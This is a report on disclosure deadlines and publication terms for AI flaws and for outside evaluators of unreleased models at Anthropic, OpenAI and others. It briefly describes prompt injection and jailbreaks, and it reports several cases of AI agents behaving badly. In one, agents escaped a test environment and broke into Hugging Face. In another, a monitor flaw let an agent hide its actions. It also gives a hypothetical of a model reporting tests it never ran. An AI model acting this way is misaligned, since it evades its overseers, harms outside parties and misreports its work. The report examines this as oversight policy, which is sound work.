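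Publication also alerts people who don't know they have a problem. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, recommends applying the disclosure policies of computer security to AI because too many organisations adopt AI systems without knowing how attackers can deceive or manipulate them. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication can have this benefit, but think it is small when everyone can already see how people might misuse a technology. It is larger for a hidden weakness like ChatGPT's. Nasr's team thought the best tests then available would have missed it, because OpenAI had trained the model to behave like a helpful assistant, which concealed almost all of the memorised text.

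The last reply is that someone other than the developer may be able to reduce the harm. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal based on interviews with 66 experts, lists what others could do if they learned of a dangerous capability early. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders better, and governments could use a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities to repair critical infrastructure. These measures take the place of a patch, but they work best if defenders hear of the capability before attackers do. The proposal therefore recommends warning defenders privately and giving them as much time as possible before the public learns of it. A software deadline instead limits the time, because the vendor might waste it. The time these defenders need also depends little on how fast the developer works. Updating a filter may take a few days,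 while protecting a country's electricity grid could take years.

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument therefore applies best to dangerous capabilities and to methods of misuse that work with many models. It is weak for defects that a developer can fix centrally. It doesn't address the conduct of AI laboratories, except for a remark in the conclusion that holding laboratories accountable requires openness about their internal projects.

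### Can anyone rediscover a flaw in an unreleased model?

People rediscover a software flaw by examining their own copy of the program or by sending requests to a public service. Outsiders can do neither with a model that a company uses only internally. They also can't work out its behaviour from general knowledge of the field, as a programmer might guess at a common coding mistake, because that behaviour comes from the model's particular training. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic said their main reason for shorter deadlines was that AI makes rediscovery more likely. That reason doesn't apply here, because even an attacker with an excellent AI system can't examine or query the model.

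The earlier arithmetic on secrecy compared *p*, the chance that attackers use a secret flaw on a given day, with *q*, the chance that they use a published one. For an unreleased model, both are close to zero, because attackers can't reach the model even if they know about the flaw. The risk of attack is therefore no reason to hurry publication, but the developer also can't claim that secrecy protects users from attack, unless the same details would help someone attack a model that is already public. The decision about when to publish has to rest on something other than the risk of attack.

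An embargo on a finding about an unreleased model lets the developer repair the flaw before any outsider can exploit it, a chance software vendors seldom have. Once the model is released, everyone can start looking for flaws, and the finding is much like any other about a public model.

Three other risks might justify haste even before release.

An employee or partner with access might misuse a secret model, or a thief might copy its weights. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argues that defenders will have enough time only if malicious actors don't know of the capability or can't get access to a system that has it. While the model is secure, letting people know what it can do does little harm. If somebody steals it, attackers have all the access they need, and the developer may not notice. The risk of a leak is a good reason to warn defenders in advance, but a weaker reason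 for a public deadline, because announcing that a secret model is unusually good at, say, breaking into computers also tells thieves that it is worth stealing.

A flaw in one model may also exist in others. The 2024 attack worked on models from both OpenAI and Google because both companies had offered customers similar options. Researchers can also misjudge which models a flaw affects. Nasr and his colleagues believed that, of the commercial models they had tested, their attack worked on only one version of ChatGPT. Within two months, Dropbox had got a variation of it to work on GPT-4.

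If an evaluator finds a flaw in an unreleased model, it makes sense to check whether the same developer's public models and those of its rivals share it. If they do, attackers can find the flaw there, and the usual argument for a deadline applies in full. The evaluator would also need to be free to tell the rivals, which a confidentiality agreement with the first developer might forbid. If no public model has the flaw, the protection may still be temporary. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls over time, so other developers will eventually be able to build what only one can build today. Finding a dangerous capability in a secret model can therefore give defenders early warning of what will later be widely available, but the warning is less useful the longer they have to wait for it.

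A model can do harm even if no one attacks it. Suppose an evaluator discovers that an unreleased model, which the developer uses to write software, sometimes reports that its code has passed tests that it never ran. The developer's customers receive that code every week but don't know that the model exists, so they have no reason to check the code more carefully. Publishing the finding would let customers take precautions and wouldn't help an attacker.

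Internal use is the strongest of the three reasons because the harm grows each day the developer does nothing, and the developer is both the only party that can stop it and the one that benefits from continuing. Shevlane and Dafoe's appendix allows for this kind of case by considering, instead of attackers, users who are negligent or who care more about other goals than about the risk. A developer racing its rivals could be either. The argument applies only if the harm reaches people outside the company. If the model only wastes the time of the company's own engineers, the public has no claim to be told within 90 days.

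### Why conduct has no patch

In the earlier example, a developer gives a new model access to its internal systems before completing its own safety tests. If it did so on 10 February and an embedded evaluator learned of it on 1 March, the developer might have finished the tests, restricted the model's access and written a better procedure by the end of May. Those steps are worth taking, but they would not change the evaluator's finding, which is about what happened in February.

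An embargo on a software vulnerability usually ends when the vendor releases a patch and no longer minds publication. An embargo on a finding about a developer's conduct has no such endpoint, because the developer has the same reasons for silence after a year as after a week and loses nothing by waiting. Without a deadline, the embargo could last forever. So a fixed date matters more for these findings than for software vulnerabilities, even though the developer doesn't need time to write a patch, which is the usual reason for a delay.

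A short delay before publication still lets the developer check the facts and reply, which is useful because evaluators make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues describe reports about content moderation that seem damning but reveal no real flaw, and an evaluator who sees only part of a company could easily misread what they find there. The developer can also ask for redactions. These steps should take less time than repairing an operating system.

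Some findings about a developer's conduct include an ordinary security vulnerability. For example, an evaluator might learn that too many employees can copy a model's weights. The developer can fix this, but a thief might discover it first, so the evaluator should withhold the details until the repair or a deadline, whichever comes first. The evaluator can report the developer's carelessness earlier if it can do so without showing a thief how to steal the weights.

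People deciding whether to buy a model or allow its release need to know about skipped tests before they decide. A report published 90 days later may describe a model the company has already replaced.

A deadline may also put pressure on an AI developer with less risk to the public than in software. When Project Zero publishes an unfixed flaw, the vendor hurries partly because attackers can now harm its customers. When an evaluator publishes evidence that a company skipped a safety test, the company faces embarrassment, questions from regulators and perhaps lost sales, but its users are in no more danger than before. If the company knows the publication date in advance, it has a reason to finish the tests by then so that it can say so in its reply.

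## What systems for reporting AI flaws exist, and do they set deadlines?

The researchers who gave OpenAI and other AI developers 90 days' notice chose that period themselves, following the custom in computer security. Three detailed proposals for more organised reporting of AI flaws have appeared since 2024. All three borrow from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but none includes a fixed deadline. Developers have also opened their own reporting channels, where they usually decide when a finder may publish.

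### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

The same definition of a vulnerability fits any program, but whether a model's behaviour is a flaw depends on what its developer built it to do. Cattell and colleagues want each developer to publish an extended model card with its model. The card would state the system's intent, meaning its purpose and how well it should perform, and its scope, including known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. In one of their examples, a developer promises every customer with more than 100 computers that its malware detector will have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%. A customer who showed a miss rate of 30% would have found a flaw.

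A developer could avoid reports by promising very little in its model card. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with the card for a Mistral model, which they consider too sparse for their purpose. They propose a "common use" clause, which would require the developer to add a missing use to the card if enough people use the model that way. They don't specify how many people would be enough.

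A finder would submit examples of the model's output and explain how they contradict the card. The developer could reject the report because the examples don't support the claim, aren't statistically representative, or show a problem the card excludes. The finder could then appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators. Suppose a company promises that its image generator depicts doctors in line with US demographics, and a finder submits 40 pictures that do not. The company might reply that a much larger internal sample does match. The panel could examine that sample in confidence and decide who is right.

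Cattell and colleagues set no time limit for any of these steps. They mention the 90 days that Nasr's team gave OpenAI as an example of cooperation but don't make it a rule. A deadline matters less to them because they want a panel to settle disputes before they become public. In software, a finder whose report the vendor rejects can only publish and campaign for recognition. Cattell and colleagues think this works badly for AI because many reports concern bias or politics, and a finder with an agenda could damage a sound system with selective examples. The panel could still recommend publishing a harmful problem that the card doesn't cover.

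A finder can appeal only if the developer rejects the report, not if the developer ignores it, or accepts it and does nothing. Security researchers began setting deadlines because vendors stayed silent or delayed. The team organised a trial of the process at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, with model cards and a panel, but planned to publish all the data, so the trial did not test how long a developer could keep a flaw quiet.

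### A standard report and a coordination centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, focuses more on the difficulties of reporting flaws. In their summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel argue that many researchers never report the flaws they find because they have no legal protection and no obvious place to send reports. Others tell only one developer, although the same flaw may affect several.

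The paper proposes a standard AI Flaw Report that identifies the system, gives the time of discovery, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies the flaw violates. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should also state how often the bad answer appears, because a model that gives dangerous instructions in three of 1,000 attempts needs a different response from one that gives them every time.

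They also want developers to offer safe harbour. Many companies' terms of service ban "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, cover much of what testers do. Under the proposal, a company would publish rules of engagement for testers and promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that someone had broken them. It would also let finders report anonymously and extend its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, to cover safety problems.

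The proposal calls for a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to the developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies concerned, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, the Center "should set appropriate public disclosure periods" and handle requests to extend them. The proposal gives no standard length for these periods. It argues that publication is riskier when one flaw affects several systems, and that a long chain of companies may have to act before users are safe.

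An independent body would decide when to publish a flaw, instead of the finder or the developer. But CERT/CC was independent too, and until October 2000 it kept flaws secret for as long as vendors took to fix them. A centre that depended on developers' goodwill could easily do the same unless it had a default publication date.

In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets favour a "default to disclosure" approach. Both work at HackerOne, which contributed to the paper and runs bug bounties for other companies, including Anthropic.

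### One flaw on the FLARE-AI form

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built working software for standard flaw reports. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems from developers, security bodies and public databases of AI incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for MITRE's database of attacks on AI. Nine of the 12 systems had some route to publication, but only three accepted anonymous reports.

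Organisations that receive reports said it was critical to know whether the finder had already published or was about to. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about this, so a finder who sets a deadline usually has to mention it elsewhere in the report.

FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Longpre and colleagues illustrate it with the attack by Carlini's team on the last layer of OpenAI's models, written up as if it were a new report dated 18 September 2025.

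| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Has harm already occurred? | Yes |
| Could someone with bad intent use the flaw? | Yes |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Reporter | An email address |
| System | GPT-3.5-Turbo, through ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services |
| Description | The reporter copied the last layer of two older OpenAI models and confirmed their size |
| Possible policy violation | OpenAI's terms on reverse engineering and confidential information |
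| Severity and prevalence | High; uncommon |
| Who is affected, and how | Developers and organisations; exposure of proprietary information |
| What an attacker needs | The ability to send queries |
| How to reproduce it | The query options to use, the mathematics and the code |
| Does the reporter plan to publish? | Yes, within 1 to 30 days |
| Where to disclose it | OpenAI and a general database of AI flaws |

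If the reporter answers yes to the question about child abuse material, the software blocks the submission and refers them to the authorities, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime. The example's answer about harm is debatable, because Carlini's team carried out the attack with OpenAI's permission.

The reporter can then download the report or have the software send it to chosen recipients. In the example, the reporter plans to publish by 18 October 2025. But FLARE-AI keeps no central copy and doesn't publish anything itself, so nobody would notice if the date passed. The reporter chooses the date, as Carlini's team did. OpenAI would know about the plan but wouldn't have agreed to it, and the reporter could publish sooner or not at all.

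Google and OpenAI took about three times as long to act in the real case, and the example leaves Google out altogether.

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to connect existing systems rather than replace them, and to leave control with the reporter. They advise policymakers to consider how disclosure timelines balance researchers' incentives against preventing harm, but they don't recommend a timeline. However, FLARE-AI can send security flaws, and flaws that affect many models, to CERT/CC. If CERT/CC takes on a case, its usual 45-day disclosure deadline should apply.

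### What developers accept, and on what terms

According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal programme in August 2024 to pay outsiders for finding safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic now have such programmes but keep them separate from their security channels.

OpenAI's security bounty opened in April 2023 and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Its undated terms exclude the content of a model's answers unless that content directly affects security. OpenAI explains that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and directs people to a feedback form that pays nothing. Finders must keep a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises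 its release. The team "aims to provide" this authorisation within 90 days.

This resembles Project Zero's old policy, except that the finder still needs permission to publish after 90 days. OpenAI let Dropbox publish after 55 days, so the arrangement can work quickly when the company is willing. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* of 20 November 2025, which explains how the company enters flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, does not mention 90 days (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI asks finders not to share details while it works on a fix, and discusses a publication date only once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place, so the embargo is open-ended. The policy also excludes model behaviour.

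OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, mainly for agents, AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or sending email. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, for example, and the victim's agent follows them. To qualify, the attack has to work at least half the time. The programme still excludes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI is therefore paying for the model behaviours that most resemble software bugs.

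OpenAI pays for certain jailbreaks in private campaigns. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from 23 April to 22 June 2026, offered $25,000 for a single prompt that made the model answer all five of the program's questions on biological safety. OpenAI chose the participants and placed their "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had the same condition.

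Anthropic makes a similar division. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical vulnerabilities in the company's systems, and since May 2026 Anthropic has directed these reports to a public bounty programme on HackerOne. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers model behaviour. Its participants must sign an NDA, but they may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it. An earlier round let outsiders test a safeguard that Anthropic had not yet released and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different questions.

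| Channel | Date | Does it cover model behaviour? | When may the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | Undated | Only with a direct security effect | When OpenAI permits; it aims for 90 days |
| OpenAI, CVE policy | November 2025 | No | On a date arranged after a fix or mitigation |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | March 2026 | Mainly the behaviour of agents; not jailbreaks | The announcement gives no rule |
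| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 bio bounty | April 2026 | Yes, jailbreaks on biological questions | NDA, with no end date in the published terms |
| Anthropic, security reports | Channel moved May 2026 | No | After written confirmation |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Undated | Yes | NDA |

Google's AI bounty falls between a security program and a safety program. According to Longpre and colleagues, it covers attempts to extract a model's weights and three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines, but reports about harmful content go elsewhere. They also cite a study that found that AI vendors' disclosure policies vary widely and that many vendors have no clearly defined disclosure channel.

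The NDAs have a good justification. Anyone who has a prompt that gets a model to reveal dangerous biology can use it, so there may be no safe time to publish it. However, OpenAI's NDA also covers the company's communications with the finder, so if OpenAI decided not to fix a jailbreak, the finder apparently could not say so. An NDA could instead keep the prompt secret but let the finder announce such a refusal, as Project Zero has done.

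These terms also fit poorly with HackerOne's call for disclosure by default. Cohen and Sherrets cite the company's work with Anthropic as a good example of flaw bounties, but participants in Anthropic's safety bounty can publish very little under its current terms.

Researchers who take no payment are freer, but the conditions on safe harbour limit them too. OpenAI extends safe harbour to research on model issues, which is more than its bounty covers, but only if the researchers follow its policy. For a security hole, that includes waiting for authorisation to publish, so someone who published on day 91 without permission would break the policy and might lose the protection. OpenAI also denies safe harbour to anyone who uses threats to get a response, and its policy doesn't address whether announcing a publication date counts. A deadline isn't a threat in the ordinary sense, because the finder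 demands nothing and publishes regardless of what the company does.

Safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue people who report flaws, is compatible with deadlines only if the rules allow publication after a stated period. If the rules require silence until the company agrees to publication, the promise gives finders another reason to accept an open-ended embargo.

### When several developers have the same flaw

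Software vendors often share faulty code, but AI developers may share flaws without sharing code because they train their models on similar data and in similar ways. Longpre and Appel call these flaws transferable. A jailbreak written for one model may work on another. When it does, several companies need to know, and each will respond at its own speed.

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak and tells developer A on 1 March, with a 90-day deadline that ends on 30 May. On 15 April she discovers that it also works on developer B's model, and tells B. If she publishes on 30 May, B gets only 45 days. If she gives B 90 days, publication moves to 14 July and A's embargo lasts 135 days. Developer C's model has the same weakness, but nobody has checked it, so C gets no warning in either case.

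When a jailbreak works on several developers' models, publishing it ends the embargo for all of them. If one researcher promises developer A 90 days and another reports the same jailbreak to developer B with a 30-day deadline, A effectively has that deadline too. If publication requires every developer's consent, the slowest developer determines the date. A developer that has fixed its own model may also want to announce the fix, which would tell attackers what to try on its rivals' models.

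Security researchers call it multi-party disclosure when a flaw has to be reported to several vendors. CERT/CC has coordinated such cases for years, and Vultron (2022), a protocol designed by Allen Householder, gives the process a formal structure. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a state-based model for coordinating vendors, coordinators and others affected by a flaw. Each participant is always in a defined state, such as "not yet told", "working on a fix" or "fix released", and rules determine how it moves from one state to the next. With three vendors, a coordinator could see that one was ready, another was still working and the third had not been told.

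A protocol of this kind shows who is delaying publication, but someone still has to choose the date. The simplest rule is one date for everyone, counted from the first report. Developers who are told later then have less time, so the finder has a reason to test other models before reporting to anyone. Carlini's team and Ahmed and colleagues both worked roughly this way.

If the jailbreak also works on a model that people have already downloaded, a later common disclosure date will not remove it from their copies. Only the developers can check their unreleased models for the jailbreak, and they will do so only if somebody tells them about it.

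Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies share flaw reports with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who finds a flaw therefore can't rely on one developer to tell the others. The finder can notify several developers at once through FLARE-AI, or a coordination centre could do it on the finder's behalf.

An NDA may prevent a researcher from warning other developers about a flaw their models share. If a participant in OpenAI's biological bounty found that the winning prompt also worked on Claude, the published terms of the NDA would cover that finding too. They mention no exception for warning Anthropic, so the participant would need OpenAI's permission.

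## Who decides what outside evaluators of unreleased models may publish?

Evaluators who test unreleased AI models usually have to sign a contract with the developer first, as participants in OpenAI's private bounties do. The contract determines how much of their work the public can see.

Most of the publicly known agreements involve METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how capable AI models are and whether they might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the group accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it model access and usage credits. METR can therefore pay its staff without the developers' money, but it needs a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model.

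### From approval to a week's notice

METR published its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model and six days after METR had sent the company an interim version. Lucas Sato, who worked on the report, later wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim version. He said none of this affected the conclusions.

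METR has since written that some of its earlier agreements required it to submit reports to the company for review and approval. The GPT-5 report seems to have been written under such an agreement. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed METR's conclusions. But a company with the power to approve a report also approves its description of the redactions, so readers can't use that description as an independent check.

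METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out on 19 May 2026 under better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. They also shared non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the non-public facts METR could use in the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft, "explicitly as a notice rather than a request for approval", and made small corrections after they replied.

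METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to stop. None of the companies had the right to block METR from publishing that conclusion.

The week's notice is the closest any of these agreements comes to a disclosure deadline, because METR chose the date and the companies couldn't move it. But the notice covered only the last step, and METR mentions no limit on how long a company could take to approve its own facts. Until it approved them, a company could leave the project without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

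METR openly described what it had given up to keep the companies' cooperation. It mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and rarely contested them. It avoided conspicuous comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Dropping weak claims is ordinary editing, but avoiding comparisons is more of a loss because a customer or regulator might reasonably want to know which of the four companies monitored its agents best.

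### Two exercises at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models. METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Reuters reports that the investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

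METR and Redwood published their report on 26 August, after OpenAI had redacted non-public information from it. They changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. However, they acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and cut.

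In the second exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor agents that work inside the company. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and that the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor.

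OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. These terms were worse than those METR had obtained for the Frontier Risk Report, and METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

Some secrecy made sense because an attacker or a misbehaving agent could have used the security holes the evaluators found. OpenAI later told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, although the evaluators had not checked the patches. In software, a finder would normally publish the technical details at about this point. The 61 pages remain private, and neither side has announced a release date.

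### What the evaluators asked for, and what the companies wanted

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and within days OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI executives signed later that month, included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

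Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, then set out its own conditions in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September. Apollo summarises it as a framework "centered on claim-based, publicly reported assessments". In a claim-based assessment, the evaluator tests a specific statement, such as "training did not reward this model for undermining its safeguards", and reports whether the evidence supports it. The evaluator can still publish this verdict when the developer redacts the evidence. But someone has to choose the claims, and a developer has little reason to suggest ones it would fail.

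METR published its proposals on 14 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, lists private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR was therefore asking to tell readers about redactions, which is more modest than asking developers to give them up. NDTV's report doesn't give a number of days for "timely" publication. Project Zero has always given a number, but it doesn't need a vendor's permission to look for bugs.

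More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in which evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared losing trade secrets. One said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

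Both companies partly disputed the account. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

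These replies are mostly consistent with the anonymous account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text, but a company doesn't need that approval if it can remove whatever it considers confidential.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, a few days after the Reuters story. It now sorts evaluators into three tiers:

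- Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
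- The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, with much the same right to publish. METR was the only evaluator to have reached it.

Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise that it cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

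Fixing in advance the categories of information a company may redact should make it harder for the company to hide embarrassing facts. If Anthropic skipped a safety test, a right to redact all non-public information would let it hide that, since nearly everything inside a company is non-public, but a right to redact only customer data would not. Even a narrow category can cover a great deal, though. Anthropic describes details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and an evaluator would need both to explain how quickly Anthropic's models are improving.

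Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change, so the examiner's findings can have an effect even if the public never sees them. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything and therefore relies much more on publication.

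### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The four have different jobs, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe:

- Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
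- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.
- METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests have missed, and will assess whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise such behaviour. The two sides were still discussing the scope of the second task.
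- Transluce will judge whether the safety tests that OpenAI runs after training are sufficient. In 2027 it plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether to release a model.

Apollo has given the most detail about publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its terms. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

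Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had skipped a test, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could announce the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours, and a published refusal would make readers suspicious. But the engineer might keep quiet if she knew that Apollo could ask OpenAI about her claim.

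Apollo can freely interview only employees OpenAI has approved. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

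Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral critic, but OpenAI itself conceded that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Apollo's right to publish conclusions is a real improvement on the summer's pilot, but it will be worth less if OpenAI denies Apollo access to the most important evidence from the start.

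### The terms side by side

The last row of the table relies on the general practice that OpenAI described to Reuters in October.

| Exercise | Can the developer block publication? | What can it redact? | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's GPT-5 report (August 2025) | Apparently, through a right of approval | Probably anything, for the same reason | Yes, METR did so | None reported |
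| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | No, but a company could withdraw silently beforehand | Non-public information about itself | Yes, at METR's discretion | One week's notice before publication |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot at OpenAI (October 2026) | It could hold them to a broad summary | Sensitive information | No | None reported |
| Anthropic, first tier | Yes | Anything, through its right of approval | Not reported | None reported |
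| Anthropic, second and third tiers | No | Narrow categories, which METR's terms fix in advance | Yes, and can criticise them | None reported |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic (November 2026) | No | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether the findings depended on them | None reported |
| Apollo at OpenAI (agreed November 2026) | No, but it has some control over what employees say | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions | None reported |
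| Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI (agreed November 2026) | OpenAI says it doesn't seek to approve full texts | Confidential information | Whether there were major ones | None reported |

Developers have mostly given up the right to block a whole report by an established evaluator, but they have kept the right to remove information from it. No agreement is known to set a date when that right ends.

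### Why the developers want confidentiality

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators who work on their premises could carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models for this reason, although Clubic reports that it generally tries to share such details when there is a good case for it. METR has separated its embedded team from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

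The worry about leaks is reasonable. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR held secrets from four competitors at once. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But redacting a report can't prevent leaks from the evaluator, which already has the information when the developer edits the report. Security rules and restrictions on staff address those leaks more directly.

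MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot audit of Google's Gemini by AVERI, an organisation that audits AI developers. The test ran on encrypted questions inside a secure part of Google's computers, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the model's weights. Even with these protections, AVERI gave its results only to Google, in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini.

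A second reason is that publication might help malicious users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends sharing the results of biological tests more widely only when there is high confidence that this would be safe. The Forum, which represents the developers, worries that publication could spread dangerous information or draw attention to dangerous possibilities. These concerns justify withholding the details of a dangerous capability, but not evidence that a developer skipped a safety test.

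Anthropic's third, more unusual argument is that publishing the evidence might help other companies develop AI faster, which would increase the risks METR had set out to measure. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report partly for this reason.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone is prepared for them. Outsiders cannot measure this speedup from the company's public products, because its newest models are unreleased.

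METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, records of the code staff had written, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

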